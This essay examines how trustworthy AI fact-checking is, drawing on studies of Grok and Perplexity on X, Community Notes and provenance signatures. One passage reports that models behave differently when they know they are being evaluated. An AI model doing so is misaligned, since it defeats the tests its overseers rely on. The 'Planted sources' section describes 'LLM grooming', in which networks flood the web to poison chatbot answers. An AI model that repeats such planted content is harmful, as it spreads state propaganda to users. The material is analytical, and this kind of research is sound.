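Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research propose that a trustworthy AI should have demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behavior. They would support these properties with records of *provenance*, meaning where a piece of content came from and who or what produced it. Outsiders could test parts of each property.

| Property | What outsiders can test | What is hard to see from outside |
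|---|---|---|
| Competence | Accuracy on new questions of a known kind | Whether training included similar test questions |
| Falsifiability | Whether an answer makes checkable claims and states what would prove it wrong | Whether the stated reasons produced the answer |
| Epistemic virtue | Whether the AI admits ignorance and changes its answer for good reasons | Whether it behaves differently outside tests |
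| Provenance | Whether a digital signature is valid | Whether the signed content is true |

Competence is the easiest aspect of trustworthiness to verify. Marchal and colleagues want people to agree on minimum levels of competence for each field, and experts to supervise the tests, before companies deploy AI widely in that field. The public would help decide how much error is acceptable in areas such as medicine and law. Marchal and colleagues also want tests of whether an AI keeps its knowledge consistent as the world changes. For example, an AI that learns there is a new pope should also update what it says about the views of the Catholic Church. Independent testers could do most of this testing by asking the AI questions.

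Falsifiability requires more cooperation from developers. Under the proposal, an AI should be able to explain which tools it used, how it chose its sources, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would make its conclusion fail. Readers could immediately use that last explanation to decide what to check. But Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that an AI's account of how it weighed the evidence, like other displayed reasoning, may be inaccurate. They hope that research on models' inner workings will eventually let auditors check such accounts, though they don't assume this will work on the largest models.

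Defining virtues such as honesty and humility by behavior lets testers assess them without deciding whether an AI has a mind. Testers can ask unanswerable questions and count how often the AI admits it doesn't know, or raise good and bad objections and see which ones change its answer. The results are less reliable if the AI recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Testers should therefore make some questions look like ordinary use.

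Marchal and colleagues suggest that AI agents carry secure credentials that identify details such as the developer and the model version. If every answer came with a signed version number, users could see whether a published accuracy score applied to it, and readers of a screenshot could check that the chatbot had really given the answer. The researchers also suggest that a third AI could settle disagreements between two others by examining their logs, though this would work only to the extent that the third AI didn't share their errors.

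Even a signature that works perfectly only identifies who produced a statement or image. The source can still be wrong, and somebody can attach a false caption to a genuine photograph. If only some cameras and websites support signatures, people may also use a missing one to cast doubt on real footage. For example, if MSNBC's Boston clip had circulated in an unsigned copy, people who wanted to dismiss it could also have cited the missing signature.

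## AI fact-checks in public

A chatbot that misdates a video in a private conversation misleads one person, but the same mistake in a reply on X can also mislead people who never asked. Some people who request these replies aren't looking for information. Wack and Warren used an AI to classify requests made to Grok in January and February 2026. It judged 24.4% of them to be rhetorical or to contain no question, and the researchers noticed that some users tagged Grok to mock the person who had posted. Replies to such requests can end or start arguments whether or not they are correct.

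Most replies have a small audience. Bobek and colleagues examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. The median reply had appeared on users' screens 44 times and had no likes. But a popular post can attract hundreds of requests, and the replies may contradict each other.

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got 6.8 million views on X. According to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, the person who posted it insisted that it was real and challenged others to check with Grok. Grok told the poster that the video was probably fabricated. Users tagged Grok 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared, Grok said in 31% of the replies that the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport. It sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute.

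When replies vary this much, people can choose the one they want. Suppose Grok confirms 80% of genuine videos and 31% of fakes like this one. A single confirming reply has a likelihood ratio of 80/31, or about 2.6. Now suppose someone asks up to three times and posts a screenshot of the first confirming reply. If the replies are independent, that person will get a confirmation for 99% of genuine videos and 67% of fakes, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. Readers can't tell from a screenshot how many times the person asked, so they should give it less weight than a reply to their own question.

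### How often the verdicts match those of fact-checkers

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) is the largest study of these requests. It covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

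When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. If those claims have definite answers, at least one bot was wrong each time, so at least 6.8% of the verdicts on these posts were wrong. The real figure could be much higher, because the bots can also agree on an error.

The researchers then compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its developer interface did better than the public bot, and their agreement with the fact-checkers was not clearly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. In a September 2026 revision of the study, which uses 188 posts, Wack and Warren report that Grok-3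 matched a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time.

These figures don't mean that Grok was right 54.5% or 57.9% of the time. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts and each fact-checker is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two fact-checkers will then agree 68% of the time. An AI that was always right would agree with each of them 80% of the time, and one that was right 60% of the time would agree with each of them 56% of the time. The weaker AI is 20 points less accurate than the fact-checkers, but it agrees with them only 12 points less often than they agree with each other.

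Agreement with fact-checkers can also make an AI look more accurate than it is. If it finds a fact-checker's article and repeats the verdict, it will match that fact-checker even when the fact-checker is wrong.

Some disagreements are about labels more than facts. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's replies into four categories, including one for mixed verdicts. The two agreed on 84% of all the replies, but on 99% of those that both had marked as true or false. Wack and Warren also had a Perplexity model judge the same posts as Grok. Among the claims the model could resolve, its verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Both figures are far above 52.6%, perhaps partly because they leave out Grok's mixed verdicts.

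The number of models compared also affects how often they all agree. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study published by a fact-checking platform, had five leading models rate 1,000 claims from the platform's users on a five-point scale, and all five gave the same rating on 37% of them. This makes the disagreement sound worse than it is, because five models would all agree that rarely even if each independently gave the most common verdict 82% of the time.

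### How people respond

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Seeing AI fact-checks made their beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently from each other when the researchers revealed that a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they revealed that it came from Perplexity.

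People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds have in earlier research. The bots have different owners, so owner influence is unlikely to explain this pattern, though both may depend on the same news sources. Mantzarlis notes that Grok still relies on sources that Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters.

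Hiding the model's name might reduce the split, but it would also prevent readers from looking up the model's record. The split may not occur with every design. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports that chatbots reduced trust in false headlines equally well whether or not people thought the chatbot shared their politics. People may be reacting more to what they know about Grok and its owner than to a chatbot's political leaning.

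In the same paper, AI fact-checks also changed people's trust in news when the AI was wrong or gave no clear answer. The average benefit therefore depends on accuracy. If a right verdict moves readers 10 points towards the truth and a wrong one moves them 10 points away, then on average a bot that is right 75% of the time improves their beliefs by 5 points, and one that is right half the time doesn't improve them.

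### Before and after somebody has checked

AI fact-checks are much better when a person has already investigated the claim. The clearest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The models had to predict which of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given each of more than 6,000 claims.

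The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* measures models' fact-checking by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts each label equally. Without outside information, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning before answering added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's often failed to find useful pages. When the researchers gave the models relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

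Those summaries came from the same articles that set the correct labels, so the high score mainly shows that a model can find and apply an existing fact-check. It is little evidence of how a model would do with a claim that nobody has checked yet. The low scores also partly reflect strict marking, because a model that chose "False" when PolitiFact had chosen "Pants on Fire" would be marked wrong.

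Full Fact tested Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models before this help was available. Its reporters asked them a neutral question just before publishing each fact-check, and again afterwards. Several chatbots first accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and all of them corrected themselves once the article was online. But two Gemini models kept calling a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor of New York.

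OpenAI told Full Fact that its developer interface is not the typical ChatGPT experience, and that it mattered that the questions linked to posts instead of including the images or videos themselves. Google said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them, but it did so after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were already online for Gemini to find. X did not reply. Testing through a developer interface can also make a chatbot look better than it is in public, since Renault and colleagues found that Grok did better through that interface than in public.

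The war that began in Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how much a chatbot can depend on a few people's work. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts how often Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. Mentions rose from 3 the day before the war to 147 on its first day and 214 on its second. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages, while Factnameh had published 92 fact-checks and investigations.

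Many of these replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab. Some posts claimed that genuine footage of the school came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan, much as Grok had claimed that the Boston clip was old. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeated its findings. The count doesn't measure how often Grok's replies were right, but without Factnameh, Grok would have had less evidence to draw on.

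The latest results on questions with published answers are better but still uneven. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in late 2026, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive political questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. These mistakes are easy to miss because the answers would have been right at an earlier date or in another place.

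### Planted sources

Chatbots that rely on web pages are vulnerable to manipulation by anyone who can publish one. The podcast host who invented a hot-dog championship misled them with a single blog post. Governments and their supporters can do the same on a much larger scale.

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, a Moscow-based operation that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network seems to aim mainly at influencing chatbots rather than attracting human readers. Lawfare reports that it has about 150 sites and calls the tactic "LLM grooming". The articles can enter the text that models learn from, or turn up when a chatbot searches the web.

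The tactic works best in a *data void*, a subject on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. Journalists rarely write about a made-up event before the rumour has spread, so a search for it may find only the false reports. A chatbot could then treat dozens of sites repeating the claim as independent sources, although one organisation controls them all.

In 2026, testers at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president. DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, part of a network of 13 fake news sites.

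Chatbots usually reject such claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found, in an experiment with NewsGuard, that popular chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign states. AI summaries in search engines did worse but still rejected them more often than not. These tests may overstate how well chatbots do, because somebody has already noticed and probably debunked the falsehoods that NewsGuard tracks. A new falsehood circulates for a few hours or days before that happens.

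A chatbot can cite accurate sources and still reach a wrong conclusion. DFRLab found that Grok repeatedly described an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings as apparently real, citing outlets such as CBS News and CNN. Those outlets had correctly reported that Iran struck Tel Aviv, but their reports were not evidence that the video showed the strike.

### Community Notes

In X's other system for public fact-checking, volunteers rate each note. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that the scoring algorithm favours notes rated "helpful" by people who have usually disagreed in the past, rather than counting a simple majority. X displays a note only if its score is high enough.

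An invented example shows why such agreement is informative. Suppose each of two political sides approves 80% of correct notes, 60% of wrong notes that suit its views, and 10% of wrong notes that suit the other side's. If only the side a note suits rates it, approval has a likelihood ratio of 80/60, or 1.3. If both sides must approve, and they judge independently, 64% of correct notes and 6% of wrong ones pass, a ratio of nearly 11. For comparison, the verdict of a model that is right on 75% of both true and false posts has a ratio of 3.

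The method is less effective against mistakes that have nothing to do with politics. If each side approves 60% of the notes with such mistakes, both will approve 36% of them, and the ratio falls to 1.8. The method also holds back many correct notes, 36% of them in this example.

Notes are also slow and rare. The table uses Wack and Warren's figures for 29,294 posts that people asked Grok about in early 2026.

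| | Grok's reply | Displayed Community Note |
|---|---|---|
| Typical timing | 59 seconds after the request | 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok |
| Coverage | At least 83% of requests | 3.3% of posts |
| Whose agreement it needs | Nobody's | Raters who usually disagree |
| Can it confirm that a post is true? | Yes | No |

Grok judged 51.4% of the posts to be true when it gave a clear verdict, so people seem to doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. But because of the rule against confirming posts, X displayed none of the 2,981 notes that volunteers wrote defending posts in this sample, even though raters marked these as helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading. A reader who doubted the genuine Boston clip could therefore never have seen a note confirming it.

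Readers also shouldn't be reassured when a post has no note. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. If Grok's verdicts are a fair guide, a note multiplies the odds that a post is false by about 4.4. The absence of a note multiplies them by 0.95, so it is almost no evidence that the post is true.

Grok is fast, but only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest included no evidence.

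Grok may be drawing volunteers away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how the programme would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of contributors, new notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues also saw a fall in new notes, but say they can't tell from their data whether Grok caused it. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were no more or less likely to get a displayed note. There could still be a wider effect, because volunteers who stop contributing no longer write or rate notes on any post, whether or not people asked Grok about it.

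AI now writes some of the notes as well. X began allowing this in September 2025, and Indicator reports that AI's share of the notes rated helpful rose from 11% in December to about 18% in early January. Li and Bakker tested their own AI writer over three months. They compared the 1,614 notes it posted with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using ratings from 42,521 people.

Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher. X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI's notes usually arrived later and so had fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher. The AI's notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where chatbots also struggle.

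Raters judged whether notes were helpful, which isn't the same as whether they were true. Still, this arrangement combines an AI that writes quickly with a check by people who disagree. It protects readers only if they wait for the check, and the note on the Boston clip was still unapproved when people began sharing it. A NewsGuard editor told the Columbia Journalism Review that she couldn't remember another false note spreading through screenshots before raters had finished rating it.

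Each system can also pass its errors to the other. Under the fake airport video, Grok began citing the Community Note within about a minute after the note appeared, and used it 67 times to call the video inauthentic. In the Boston case, Grok apparently relied on a bad note in the same way.

### One AI checker or many human ones

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper, argues against making an AI the central judge of what is misinformation. Its developers can't know that the AI selects claims reliably unless they know that the claims it flags are misinformation, and to know that, they already need a reliable way of identifying misinformation. Developers can test a small sample of decisions, but the rest go unchecked unless the public can dispute them.

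The paper finds expert consensus too limited as a standard. Experts agree most on the easiest questions, such as whether the Sun is a star, and political disputes are rarely about these. Unrestricted debate can fail too, because a persuasive minority may convince a majority of something false. It is also too much to expect ordinary people to all learn to spot misinformation.

The paper favours relying on many human *knowledge intermediaries*, such as journalists, bloggers and civic groups, who carry information from experts to the public. These intermediaries criticise each other and know what particular audiences care about and whom those audiences trust. An AI could be one more intermediary, but it should not regulate the others.

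The main reply is that human fact-checkers can't keep up. Factnameh published 92 pieces in 40 days of war, while X users sent the two bots about 1.7 million English-language requests in under eight months. The paper acknowledges the case for AI, that many quick and roughly accurate verdicts could do more good in total than a few careful ones. Wack and Warren found about thirty Grok answers for every post with a displayed note.

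A fast verdict is less useful if hardly anyone sees it, and the median reply in 2025 had only 44 views. It is also less useful if it is wrong, which is most likely in the first hours of a story. The circularity, however, is less severe than the paper suggests, because testers can score an AI on claims that later evidence settled beyond reasonable dispute, such as whether a video existed before the event it supposedly shows. This method doesn't cover contested political judgments, where the argument for many intermediaries is strongest.

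The argument is also stronger against an AI that deletes or hides posts than against one that replies to them, because other people can still answer a reply. The greater danger from replies is that they could reduce the audience and income of the people whose work they repeat. An AI that used fact-checkers' articles to answer millions of questions would have much less to draw on if those fact-checkers closed.

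### A breaking story and a settled fact

Lange's four conditions for withholding deference give very different results for two kinds of public verdict. In a real example, Grok confirmed in its replies that the fake video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. In an invented but realistic example, a post says that Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971, a reader doubts it, and Grok replies that it is true.

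| Reason to withhold deference | The airport video | Swiss women's vote |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the AI's validated domain | Yes: it concerns new footage | Probably not: it is a well-documented historical fact |
| There are recurring errors | Yes: Grok had misjudged material from earlier crises | No known pattern |
| A comparable authority disagrees | Yes, once the Community Note appeared | No: standard reference works agree |
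| The reader has evidence the AI lacks | Only a few readers, such as people at the airport | Perhaps a relative's memories |

Strictly, Lange's rule doesn't cover the airport video, since Grok was not a recognised authority on new footage. Its reply is still some evidence. If a reader starts out thinking that the video is as likely to be real as fake, the reply's likelihood ratio of 2.6 raises the chance that it is real to 72%, or odds of 2.6 to 1. The reader would need odds of at least 4 to 1 to accept it, so they should wait or look for a report from someone who has seen the airport. Another reply from Grok would add little, since all of its replies may rest on the same misleading reports.

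Most readers can accept the Swiss verdict, and checking it takes a minute. But a reader whose grandmother remembers voting in Lausanne in 1960 would have good reason to look again, because the AI may not have considered evidence like this. Her memory would fit the verdict, since Lausanne is in the canton of Vaud, which let women vote in cantonal and local elections from 1959. If someone had reposted Grok's reply without the word "federal", however, her memory would have correctly contradicted the post.
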